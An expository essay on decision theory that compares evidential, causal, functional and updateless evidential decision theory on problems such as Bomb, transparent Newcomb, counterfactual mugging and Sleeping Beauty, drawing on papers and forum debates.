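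EDT and CDT both recommend paying $100 to take Right, while FDT recommends Left. If your function outputs "Right" on seeing the bomb, you almost certainly lose $100. If it outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and planted no bomb, so you lose nothing except in the one in a trillion trillion case where you burn to death. FDT therefore recommends Left unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times as bad for you as losing $100.

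MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what the world is like and what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. EDT always follows this principle. FDT already violates it with the transparent boxes, when the agent leaves behind $1,000 that she can see, though she still gets a million dollars.

Bomb also differs in how often FDT's followers end up in the situation described. People who would take one transparent box on seeing it full usually do see it full, whereas people who would take Left on seeing a bomb almost never see one. If you are about to follow FDT's advice in Bomb, you can infer that the predictor has made one of its extremely rare errors about you.

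One commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated version of you sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left, so the real bomb must be the result of an error. What you would do on seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so FDT recommends Right, as EDT does. The theories disagree only if the simulated version also sees a bomb.

Demski defends FDT's answer even when it differs from EDT's. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He says we should judge agents by how well they do on average, given the probabilities in that construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's method and her error rate. By those probabilities, someone who would take Left has trillion-trillion-to-one odds of doing better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares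 an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at such odds and then calls the bet irrational. If MacAskill had stipulated only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would treat this as a different problem and recommend Right.

The comparison with the gambler is not quite fair, because he has already lost and has nothing left to decide, whereas you can still pay $100 and live. A closer parallel would be a gambler who bet on credit, lost, and could now walk away without paying. His bet was a good one, but that doesn't by itself show that he should pay.

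A similar disagreement arose in the comments on MacAskill's essay. One commenter argued that even a purely selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. Another answered that she could say she had made no such commitment and that, given her selfish values, taking Right was now rational. The first commenter agreed.

### The exchange in 2026

The argument about Bomb started again in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay describes a case in which everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. If you would, he wakes you, and if not, he leaves you asleep. His predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for you.

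Thirty years after you wake, FDT recommends cutting off your leg, because people who would do so are far more likely to wake. EDT recommends keeping it, since you already know that you woke. The essay considers the reply that the act is beneficial because people disposed to perform it do better. It answers that decision theory is about which acts are rational, not which dispositions are good to have. When you choose, you already know all the effects of cutting off your leg, and none of them are good.

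*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply published four days later, compares Bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist loses too, because he has wasted effort and attracted police attention. He therefore attacks only companies he expects to pay. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing to taking Left. The extortionist almost never attacks a company with a firm policy of refusing, but once in a trillion trillion times he misjudges such a company, and it loses its data.

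According to the reply, critics judge the agent's choice within the branch it has reached, while defenders judge its policy across all branches. The reply's author doesn't think the meaning of "rational" settles who is right. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should honour a commitment once doing so no longer benefits it.

The comparison makes FDT's advice look less strange, since many people admire a refusal to pay ransom even when it leads to a worse outcome. But real refusals also discourage future attacks, and MacAskill designed Bomb to exclude this benefit. If refusing seems sensible because it deters attacks, the comparison gives little support to taking Left.

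Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and threatens damage worth $1,000,000, but blackmails only people she predicts will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, and FDT recommends refusing even to a victim who has already received the demand. If the error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and FDT recommends paying. EDT recommends paying at any error rate, because the victim knows that the threat is real.

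A second reply, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), tries to make FDT's advice more acceptable by presenting it as a commitment to keep rather than an account of which acts are rational. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the discussion of FDT has taken place.) It asks readers to make a single general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. In its version of Bomb, taking Right means hours of cleaning up glitter, and the predictor has explicitly forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb. Your earlier self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death to avoid almost certain hours of cleaning. You therefore take Left out of loyalty to that earlier self, even though it is a terrible choice by any other standard.

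This explains why someone might take Left, but it doesn't show that a person who never made the commitment has any reason to take Left. The essay argues that the commitment is plainly worth making in advance, and an evidential agent could agree. But if she kept it after seeing the bomb, she would no longer be following standard EDT, which tells her to choose using everything she now knows.

The same essay separates two questions that comparisons of EDT and FDT often treat as one. The first is whether to use conditioning or intervening to work out what would happen if the agent chose differently. The second is whether she should choose as her earlier self would have wanted or by what she has learned since. The transparent boxes, the termite letter, John's red light and Bomb all depend on the second question, because in each case an evidential agent asked beforehand would have favoured the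 policy that FDT recommends. Whichever advice one prefers, these cases refute the same-beliefs version of the equivalence claim. Demski's robots also refuted it, but the agents in these cases may know exactly what they value.

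## Can an evidential agent match FDT after an observation?

In the transparent boxes, the termite letter and Bomb, an evidential agent departs from FDT's policy only after she has made an observation. She might keep to that policy in two ways. She could go on choosing between policies as if she had not yet looked, which changes EDT's formula. Or she could keep the formula but consider that, if the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation. What she sees would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

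### Choosing a policy

A policy assigns an act to each possible observation. Updateless EDT tells the agent to choose the policy π that maximises

E[V | POLICY = π]

POLICY = π is the proposition that she has policy π. The rule no longer includes OBS = x, but it is still evidential because she conditions on a proposition about herself instead of intervening.

With the transparent boxes, she can respond in two ways to a full box B and in two ways to an empty one, so she has four policies. The predictor is again right 99% of the time about what she would do if she saw that box B was full.

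| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $10,010 |

Updateless EDT recommends the policy in the top row, so an agent who finds box B full leaves the $1,000 in the other box, as FDT recommends.

She could reach the same answer by widening her statistical reference class. Suppose 20,000 people have faced the transparent boxes. Half of them would take only box B if they saw it full, and the other half would take both. Everyone takes both if box B is empty. Box B was full for 9,900 people in the first half and 100 in the second. Among these 10,000 people, everyone who took only box B got $1,000,000, and everyone who took both got $1,001,000. The difference is still $1,000 if she narrows the group by age,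 upbringing or way of reasoning, so no class limited to people who saw a full box can make one-boxing look better.

Once she includes the people who saw an empty box, the first half averages $990,010 and the second half $11,000, the same figures as in the table. But she has to sort people by their policies, not by what they did. If she sorts them by what they did, the 9,900 people who took only box B got $1,000,000 each, and the 10,100 who took both averaged about $10,900. An agent who relied on those averages would take only box B even when she saw that it was empty, and leave with nothing.

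Comparing policies while still conditioning on the full box is not enough either, since the agent is then back to comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out, she has to both evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she has observed.

This seems to break the requirement to use all of one's evidence, which stopped the feverish patient from relying on figures for the whole population. Under updateless EDT she can still act on her fever, because a policy can send feverish patients to hospital and keep the others at home. But she chooses the policy by averaging over a set of possibilities that includes some she now knows did not come about.

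The same change removes the other disagreements. A policy of paying when the termite letter arrives is no evidence about termites, so updateless EDT recommends refusing, which has an average loss of $10,000, compared with $10,990 for paying. In John's case, half the prisoners face torture under either policy, so he keeps his dollar. In Bomb, updateless EDT and FDT both recommend taking the box with the bomb in it, so anyone who rejects FDT because of Bomb has the same reason to reject updateless EDT.

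### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor who never errs tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. He tells you all this, shows you that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the money.

EDT recommends refusing, since you know that the coin landed tails and that paying would lose you $100 and gain you nothing. Updateless EDT recommends paying, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. FDT also recommends paying. Paying remains the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

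People who leave $1,000 in a transparent box usually go home with a million, but in counterfactual mugging, everyone who hands over the $100 ends up poorer, and the benefit goes to people whose coin landed heads. Counterfactual mugging therefore isolates the effect of not updating. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for an example that distinguishes an agent who evaluates policies but updates on observations from one who doesn't update at all. Demski answered with counterfactual mugging, where an agent who has updated on seeing tails values even the policy of paying at −$100.

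Demski also said there that an updating version of FDT would be much the same as Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which refuses to pay. If so, FDT pays because it doesn't update, and treating the choice as a function's output isn't enough to make an agent pay.

### Six theories on three problems

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* contains the most systematic comparison of updateless EDT with FDT. A mechanised graph gives each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which for a single decision is the same as her policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her decision rule to her decision and to the prediction's mechanism. In the transparent version, an arrow also runs from the prediction to her decision, because she sees what is in the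 boxes before she chooses.

In this framework, a theory can evaluate either the decision or the decision rule. It can do so by conditioning or by intervening, and an intervention can follow physical or logical causation. The difference matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where both players run the same source code. A physical intervention changes how the code compiles on your machine and leaves your twin alone. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so your twin changes too. This gives six theories:

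| Theory | Evaluates | By | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Act, given the observation | Conditioning | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Act, given the observation | Physical intervention | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | Act, given the observation | Logical intervention | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Policy | Conditioning | One box | One box | Cooperate |
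| Updateless CDT | Policy | Physical intervention | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Policy | Logical intervention | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(A sentence in the paper has CDT taking one of the transparent boxes, but its table and CDT's formula both have it taking two.)

Updateless EDT and FDT give the same answers to all three problems. Updateless CDT differs from them only in the twin problem, because neither player's policy physically affects the other's. FDT needs logical causation to cooperate there, while an evidential agent only needs to know that her policy is evidence of her twin's.

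The paper concludes that updateless EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT" and gives a practical reason to prefer updateless EDT. In principle, someone could estimate updateless CDT's probabilities by assigning policies to agents at random and recording how they do. But nobody can say what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a function's output everywhere at once, so an FDT agent doesn't know how to learn those effects. An evidential agent can use records of similar agents.

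However, those records help less with policies than with acts. Of the 20,000 people in the earlier example, 10,000 found box B empty and took both boxes. We can't tell from what they did which of them would have left the $1,000 behind if box B had been full. An updateless evidential agent would need some other way to tell, such as reading their source code or asking them.

The two rows' agreement on three problems isn't a proof, but it has a simple explanation. For agents who have observed nothing, EDT and FDT agree if the agent acts as her function directs and nothing upstream of its output affects the payoff by another route. Updateless EDT doesn't condition on observations, so it agrees with FDT under the same condition even after the agent has made an observation. All three problems satisfy this condition. Demski's robots don't, which is why updateless EDT fails to match FDT there. The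 paper says that updateless EDT and FDT seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers consider questionably well-defined, and gives the smoking lesion as its example.

In the termite letter problem, the match between EDT and FDT depends on dropping the update from both theories. If both updated on the letter, FDT would hold the probability of termites fixed while setting the function's output and would refuse to pay, whereas EDT would pay.

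Thinking in terms of policies also avoids a contradiction in some versions of the transparent problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice, whatever the agent sees, and fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. An agent who takes both boxes when box B is full and one when it is empty makes every prediction wrong, so the predictor can't be reliable. If the prediction concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, as in the version used here, no policy can force the predictor to be wrong.

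### Garrabrant's three axes

Carlsmith began the same exchange by asking whether anyone had a case in which FDT and updateless EDT give different verdicts. Demski thought it takes a puzzle called Troll Bridge to make evidential and causal versions of these theories really differ, and that EDT fails there while variants of FDT often succeed. But much of the discussion was about what FDT is.

Garrabrant described a cube whose three axes are whether an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm or a physical object, whether it evaluates its options by conditioning or intervening, and whether it updates. He said that the 2017 paper on FDT was mostly about the first axis, because other decision theorists had hardly considered it. He said that most people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also favoured not updating, but that the choice between conditioning and intervening was more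 controversial. He partly believed that an ideal reasoner would identify with its algorithm, not update, and condition.

Rob Bensinger, who posted the exchange, said that FDT was meant to be neutral between conditioning and intervening, and that the paper used interventions because they seemed easier to explain. On that reading, updateless EDT for an agent who identifies with its algorithm is a version of FDT. But the paper's formula uses the do-operator, which denotes an intervention, and most critics have taken that formula to define FDT.

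*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reduces the cube's eight positions to six by merging the algorithmic axis into the axis for conditioning and intervening. Whether an agent thinks of itself as an algorithm or as a physical object then becomes a choice between logical and physical causation, which matters only to a theory that intervenes. It makes no difference to an evidential agent whether she takes herself to be choosing what she does here and now or what agents like her do in situations like this, because evidence about the first is already evidence about the second.

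Demski preferred to divide the algorithmic axis further, by whether an agent thinks it controls only its own body, what all its instances do now, or their whole policy. Someone who thinks they control what all their instances do now, but not their policy, can handle Newcomb's problem and still be baffled when the boxes are transparent. Demski thought this had once been common on LessWrong.

He also raised the problem, which every updateless theory faces, of which probabilities the agent should go back to. Suppose you once thought it equally likely that you would meet the counterfactual mugger or a rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. By those probabilities, a policy of paying the mugger is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475, and refusing is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. Once you know you are facing the mugger, but before he tosses the coin, paying is worth $4,950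 and refusing is worth nothing. Demski said he had at times thought that not updating was doomed, and that agents would need some other reason to pay. FDT has the same problem, because the P in its formula must also be a distribution from before the observation. If the two theories go back to different moments, they can disagree for that reason alone.

### An agent who may be a simulation

So far the evidential agent has matched FDT by changing her rule. She may not need to if the predictor works by simulation.

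Suppose the predictor runs a simulation in which the agent sees a full box B. The predictor then fills the real box B if the simulated agent takes only that box and leaves it empty if she takes both, with a 1% chance of a mistake either way. The simulated agent has the same thoughts and sees the same boxes as the real agent, so neither can tell which she is. Both want the real agent to have as much money as possible.

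An evidential agent now sees a full box. If she takes both boxes, the simulated agent did so too, and the real box B is probably empty. In that case, she is probably the simulation, looking at a full box that isn't real, so seeing a full box no longer guarantees her the million.

To calculate the expected value of each act, she needs a rule for updating on what she sees. One option is the Self-Sampling Assumption with a minimal reference class, which contains only observers who see what she sees. Under this rule, the only effect of an observation is to rule out possible worlds in which nobody makes it. Here the simulated agent sees a full box in every possible world, so no world is ruled out. The probability that the real box is full is 99% if the agent takes one box and 1% if she takes both, so the expected values are $990,010 and $11,000. FDT gives the same values, although she has followed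 the standard EDT formula and used everything she knows.

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If the predictor finds out whether you would pay by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, someone hears "tails" whichever way the real coin lands. The probability of heads therefore stays at 50% after you hear it, and paying has an expected value of $4,950.

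The predictor in Bomb simulated the agent. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, an evidential agent who can't rule out being the simulation will take Left, as FDT recommends. For EDT to recommend Right, MacAskill must stipulate that the agent knows it is real.

In the termite letter case, whether an evidential agent matches FDT can depend on the updating rule. Suppose the predictor simulates the homeowner reading the letter to see whether she would pay. The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers in her situation. If she would pay, the simulated and real homeowners both read the letter when there are no termites, but only the simulated one reads it when there are termites. If she would refuse, both read it only when there are termites.

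| Updating rule | Termites if she pays | Termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reference class | 1% | 1% | $10,990 | $10,000 |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 0.5% | 2% | $6,020 | $19,800 |

With the minimal reference class, EDT recommends that she refuse, as FDT does, but with the Self-Indication Assumption it recommends that she pay. EDT also recommends paying under the Self-Sampling Assumption if the reference class includes both homeowners, whatever they see. The figures are the same as under the Self-Indication Assumption because every possible world contains exactly two homeowners.

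### Counting the same evidence twice

Philosophers have studied this effect in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, which also follows from using the minimal reference class, while "thirders" answer 1/3, in line with the Self-Indication Assumption.

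*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), a paper on beliefs about one's own place in the world, gives an example in which an evidential thirder chooses badly. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 per awakening if it landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of choosing Left is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and one of choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. An evidential thirder who wakes up values Left at 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right.

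From the advance point of view, her mistake is to count the second awakening twice. It raises her confidence in tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and it also doubles the winnings she expects on tails, because she takes her choice as evidence that she chooses the same way both times. An evidential halfer counts it only in the winnings, so she gets the advance figures of 2.5 for Left and 2 for Right and chooses Left. A causal thirder counts it only in the probability. She also chooses Left, because she values it at 5/3 and Right at 2/3 × 2 = 4/3.

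*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out an argument from Briggs (2010), who used the same effect to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent will accept although together they guarantee a loss. With the small sweetener in Briggs's bets set at $1, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which she should accept. At each awakening, she is offered a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, so she values this bet at 1/3 × −$19 + 2/3 × $12 = $1.67 and accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins $17 and loses $19, and if it landed tails, she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 either way. An evidential halfer values the second bet at −$3.50 and declines it.

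Paul Christiano's calculator case, which the same essay discusses, involves no memory loss. A calculator that is 99% reliable shows that a mathematical statement is true, and you had given the statement a 50% chance. There are 100 copies of you with separate calculators, and all of them care about the group's total winnings. If the statement is true, 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, one does. You are offered a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If you update to 99% and then count the copies who bet with you, the bet seems to be worth 0.99 × $99 − 0.01 × $1,000, or about $88. Judged in advance, it is worth 0.5 × $99 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$450.50. The evidential agent gets the sensible odds of 99 to 1 only if she leaves her probability at 50% and counts the copies who bet with her.

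### How far the match extends

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat such problems as games in which a single player can't always tell which decision point she has reached. These players include an agent who is simulated before she acts in the real world, since she doesn't remember what her simulation saw. They pair EDT with generalized halving and CDT with generalized thirding. Under either pairing, a player following the best strategy she could have chosen in advance never has a reason to depart from it.

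But she may also have no reason to depart from a worse one. In one of their games, she chooses L, C or R at points of one type, which she may reach more than once, and X or Y at points of another type. If l, r, x and y are the probabilities with which she chooses L, R, X and Y, her expected payoff is 5lrx + ry. If she always chooses R and Y, her payoff is 1. She can't improve on this by changing her choices at only one type of point, because her payoff is r if she still always chooses Y, and X adds nothing if she never chooses L. But if she chooses L and R equally often, and always chooses X, her expected payoff is 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.25.

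Updateless EDT compares whole policies, so it finds the better strategy. FDT's formula, taken literally, sets only the output for the input the agent has received, so an FDT agent who expected to choose R and Y elsewhere could get stuck at 1, as an evidential halfer could. (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* treats FDT as choosing a whole decision rule, for simplicity.) However, Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means that probably no method solves every case quickly. They show the same for finding a strategy from which an evidential halfer would not depart.

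According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that evidential halfers follow the best advance policy depends on two assumptions. The first is that other agents act as the agent does if and only if they are in exactly her epistemic situation. The second is that she cares about their payoffs as much as her own.

The first assumption fails when agents who see different things still choose alike. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that evidential agents can then be exploited whether they are halfers or thirders. For example, suppose Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads, in a white room or a black room with equal probability, and twice if it lands tails, once in each room. She has no reason to treat the colours differently, so her choice in one room is evidence of her choice in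 the other. At each awakening, she can take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads.

In advance, a policy of accepting the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50 to Beauty. When she wakes in a white room, she rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and she woke only in a black one. Her probability for tails rises to 2/3 under either rule, so she values accepting at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about $0.33, and takes the bet. If she also accepted an even bet of $2.50 on heads beforehand, she loses $0.50 either way. The version of John's case with one bright flash and one dim one has the same structure. An updateless EDT agent declines Beauty's bet and keeps John's dollar.

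The second assumption fails for selfish agents. A simulated agent who doesn't care whether the real one gets rich has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, and a real agent who knows she might be such a simulation will reason differently from one who shares the real agent's goals. FDT and updateless EDT don't need this assumption in the transparent problem, because the agent evaluates her policy by her own expected payoff.

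### Predictors who don't simulate

A predictor might rely on psychological tests, or on a proof about the agent's source code, without creating a simulated agent who sees a full box. An evidential agent who knows this also knows that she is real and that the million is in front of her, so she takes both boxes. FDT still recommends taking one, as long as the prediction depends on her decision function, so self-locating uncertainty can't make the theories agree in this case.

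She has to be very sure of the predictor's method, though. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulated her, and that it is 99% accurate whether or not it did. With the minimal reference class, taking only box B is then worth about $999,900 and taking both about $503,500. If she takes both, she would see a real full box only after a rare mistake by the predictor, but she could see a simulated one without any mistake. Seeing a full box therefore turns even a small suspicion that she is a simulation into a large one. Taking both boxes is better only if she initially puts the chance that the predictor simulated her below about one in 100,000.

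It may also matter whether the simulation is conscious. If it isn't, an agent who is sure of her own consciousness could infer that she is real. A defender of the simulation argument can reply that an accurate simulation would make the same inference and wrongly conclude that it is real, so the agent shouldn't trust the inference. That reply persuades only people who think she has no evidence of her consciousness beyond what the simulation would also report.

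Carlsmith objects to adopting beliefs for the sake of the bets they lead to. He says an evidential agent who wants to bet a certain way can simply bet that way, just as someone who wants to take only one of the transparent boxes should do so without persuading herself that they are opaque. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* agrees that an agent's beliefs shouldn't depend on her decision theory or on whether she is altruistic. It keeps the Self-Indication Assumption as a serious option and accepts that EDT will then sometimes depart from the best advance policy.

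### Is an updateless evidential agent still following EDT?

If the self-locating route works only for some predictors, the general claim that EDT can match FDT depends on having the agent choose policies. Critics can object that an agent who does this is no longer following EDT. The standard formula conditions on everything the agent has observed, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses the name "EDT" without a qualifier only for the version that does so. It objects to the updateless version on the grounds that, once the coin has landed tails, the world in which it landed heads doesn't exist. On this view, an agent should commit to paying beforehand if she has the chance, but if she meets the mugger without having committed, she has no reason to pay.

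*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers one reply, treating updating as a separate question from conditioning, so that a theory is evidential if it conditions, whatever it conditions on. Christiano goes further and holds that updating shouldn't be an input to EDT at all. In his view, updated probabilities summarize how an evidential agent should bet, which she works out from her earlier probabilities. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also prefers advance evaluation for AI systems and for teams, because such an agent should care about its effect on the overall result even if it controls only its present choice. One technical advantage of advance evaluation is that the agent never has to form beliefs about being in a situation it can't be in. If the predictor were perfect, someone disposed to take both transparent boxes would have to form such beliefs on seeing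 a full one.

Whatever it is called, the change is a problem for people who accepted EDT because of Jeffrey's theory of utility. On that theory, the value of "I take both boxes" depends on the agent's probabilities at the time. Once she has seen the million, taking both boxes is more desirable to her than taking one, and so is having the policy of taking both. An updateless evidential agent therefore picks the option that is less desirable given her present beliefs. Defenders of EDT used to say that only their opponents would do this.

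## Does it matter whether the agent conditions on its algorithm's output or intervenes on it?

Suppose an evidential agent is as close to a functional agent as she can be. Each agent chooses policies, doesn't update on what she sees, and has a model of the world that contains a variable F for the output of her decision function. The evidential agent picks the policy π that maximises E[V | F = π], and the functional agent picks the one that maximises E[V | do(F = π)]. In most of the examples below, neither agent observes anything before choosing, so a policy is just an act.

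In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on F and intervening on it give the same figures, but they can differ for two reasons. The agent may give one of the outputs probability zero, in which case she can't condition on it. Or something that influences F may also affect the payoff by another route.

### Supposing that a function gave a different output

To intervene on F, a functional agent has to suppose things that are logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterpossibles.

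To avoid the impossible supposition, they considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. She would go through a list of other functions, work out how well she would do with each, and copy the best one. But Newcomb's predictor has modelled the function she really uses, which searches the list and isn't on it. To keep the prediction tied to her choice, she must suppose that her real function behaves like the one she is considering, which is the supposition she wanted to avoid. Schwarz proposes that she instead suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A. If she conditions on this, she avoids the difficulty, because her existing probabilities already link kinds of agent to predictions. This works only while she is unsure which kind she is.

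MacAskill thinks the problem is more fundamental. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the nearest world in which a sum comes out differently might have radically different laws, or every statement might be true there, since anything follows from a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. And a functional agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction of her act would change.

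The comparison with mathematicians supports conditioning better than it supports intervening. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician can treat its falsehood as possible. But an agent following functional decision theory has to keep comparing "one box" with "two boxes" even when she is nearly certain which one her function outputs.

### The operator FDT lacks

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote FDT's rule with an operator called "true". Applied to a mathematical sentence, it was meant to turn the agent's probabilities into a description of how things would be if that sentence held. One could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. The agent would then choose the a that maximises

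E[V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)]

But Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't clear how to define such an operator. Their published rule therefore gives the agent a graph G and applies Pearl's do operator to it. The graph's arrows determine which predictions, acts and mathematical facts change with the function's output, so the graph must already contain the answers that the undefined operator would have computed. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

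In a footnote, they mention another solution. Some functional decision theorists hope for a way to condition on mathematical statements, so that the agent could maximise

E[V | FDT(P, x) = a]

They call this rule "an evidential version of FDT", and our evidential agent follows it. They set it aside because they had no definition of conditional probability that worked for false mathematical sentences.

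Dai prefers this version. In a remark quoted in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Soares says Dai is holding out for an account of counterpossibles that comes from conditioning under logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out). Soares tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to allow this. He recalled that the disagreement was one reason Dai declined to be a co-author.

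In Dai's own explanation, the agent conditions on a mathematical statement of the form "source code X outputs Y" instead of "I make this decision". He thinks that treating "I" as a basic part of the agent's picture of the world leads to all kinds of problems. The mathematical statement is false for every Y except one, so to condition on it, the agent needs to give some probability to false statements it hasn't yet ruled out, just as you can give several answers to 123 × 456 some probability before you multiply.

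Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every logical truth probability 1. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, relaxes that requirement. Demski considers it significant progress, but he said in his comments on MacAskill's essay that so far it had yielded only a logically uncertain form of evidential conditioning, which behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

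### One dollar or a hundred

The cosmic ray problem, in which a rare ray reverses the agent's choice between $1 and $100 and costs her a $1,000 check-up, shows how much depends on what she conditions on. A standard evidential agent, who conditions on her bodily act, gets different advice depending on what she already believes about herself:

| What she is sure her function outputs | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 | EDT recommends |
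|---|---|---|---|
| "$1" | About $1 | $100 − $1,000 = −$900 | $1 |
| "$100" | $1 − $1,000 = −$999 | About $100 | $100 |

In each row, only a ray could cause the act she doesn't expect, so the sensible belief is self-confirming, just as the bad one is. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the bad belief misleads her only if she thinks the chance of her function outputting "$100" is less than about nine in a million. Yudkowsky and Soares say EDT goes wrong because it preserves every correlation between the act and the world, including those that exist only because of what the agent expects to do.

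Now suppose she conditions on the conclusion of her deliberation. The probability of a ray is one in a million whatever she concludes. If she concludes "$100", she nearly always gets $100, and in the rare remaining case she gets $1 and pays for the check-up. The expected value of concluding "$100" is 0.999999 × $100 − 0.000001 × $999, or about $99.999. The expected value of concluding "$1" is 0.999999 × $1 − 0.000001 × $900, or about $0.999. She takes the $100 as long as she gave that conclusion some nonzero probability, however small. Intervening on F gives the same two values.

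One defender of EDT applies this idea to an agent that usually does what it concludes but sometimes acts on impulse. The impulses may correlate with almost anything, even the laws of physics. On this view, the agent should think of itself as choosing what to conclude and ignore the impulses.

Like an FDT agent, this agent chooses what her reasoning outputs rather than what her body does, but she still evaluates that output by conditioning on it. She can do this without adopting the rest of FDT. The distinction between a decision and its performance is older than FDT, and Jeffrey's idea of ratification already relied on it. She also doesn't have to believe that her conclusion is the value of a function that other people compute. She can treat it as an event in her own head and let ordinary evidence connect it to twins and predictors.

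### When the agent already knows its answer

This repair fails if she is completely certain that her function outputs "$1", because she then can't condition on "$100". Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with pointing out in 1977 that an evidential agent's beliefs about her own acts, if suitably extreme, can make her do anything, regardless of what she knows about the world. EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible, and Christiano (2018) describes this as an important argument for CDT in *EDT vs CDT 2*, a follow-up to a defence of EDT.

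Intervening doesn't have this problem. As long as the graph specifies how the payoff depends on F, the agent can set F to a value she is sure it doesn't have. A functional agent who is certain that she will take $1 still calculates that "$100" is better, takes the $100, and learns that her prediction was wrong.

People are rarely certain of what they will do before they decide. But a perfect reasoner who knows that she follows EDT, and knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, also knows which act EDT will select. She therefore regards all her other options as impossible, just as a computer program that has proved what it will do can rule out its alternatives.

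Logic can also lead such a program to a bad choice. Suppose it can take $5 or $10. It looks for proofs about what each act would pay and takes the act with the best payoff it can prove. If it proved the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. So if the program can prove the statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

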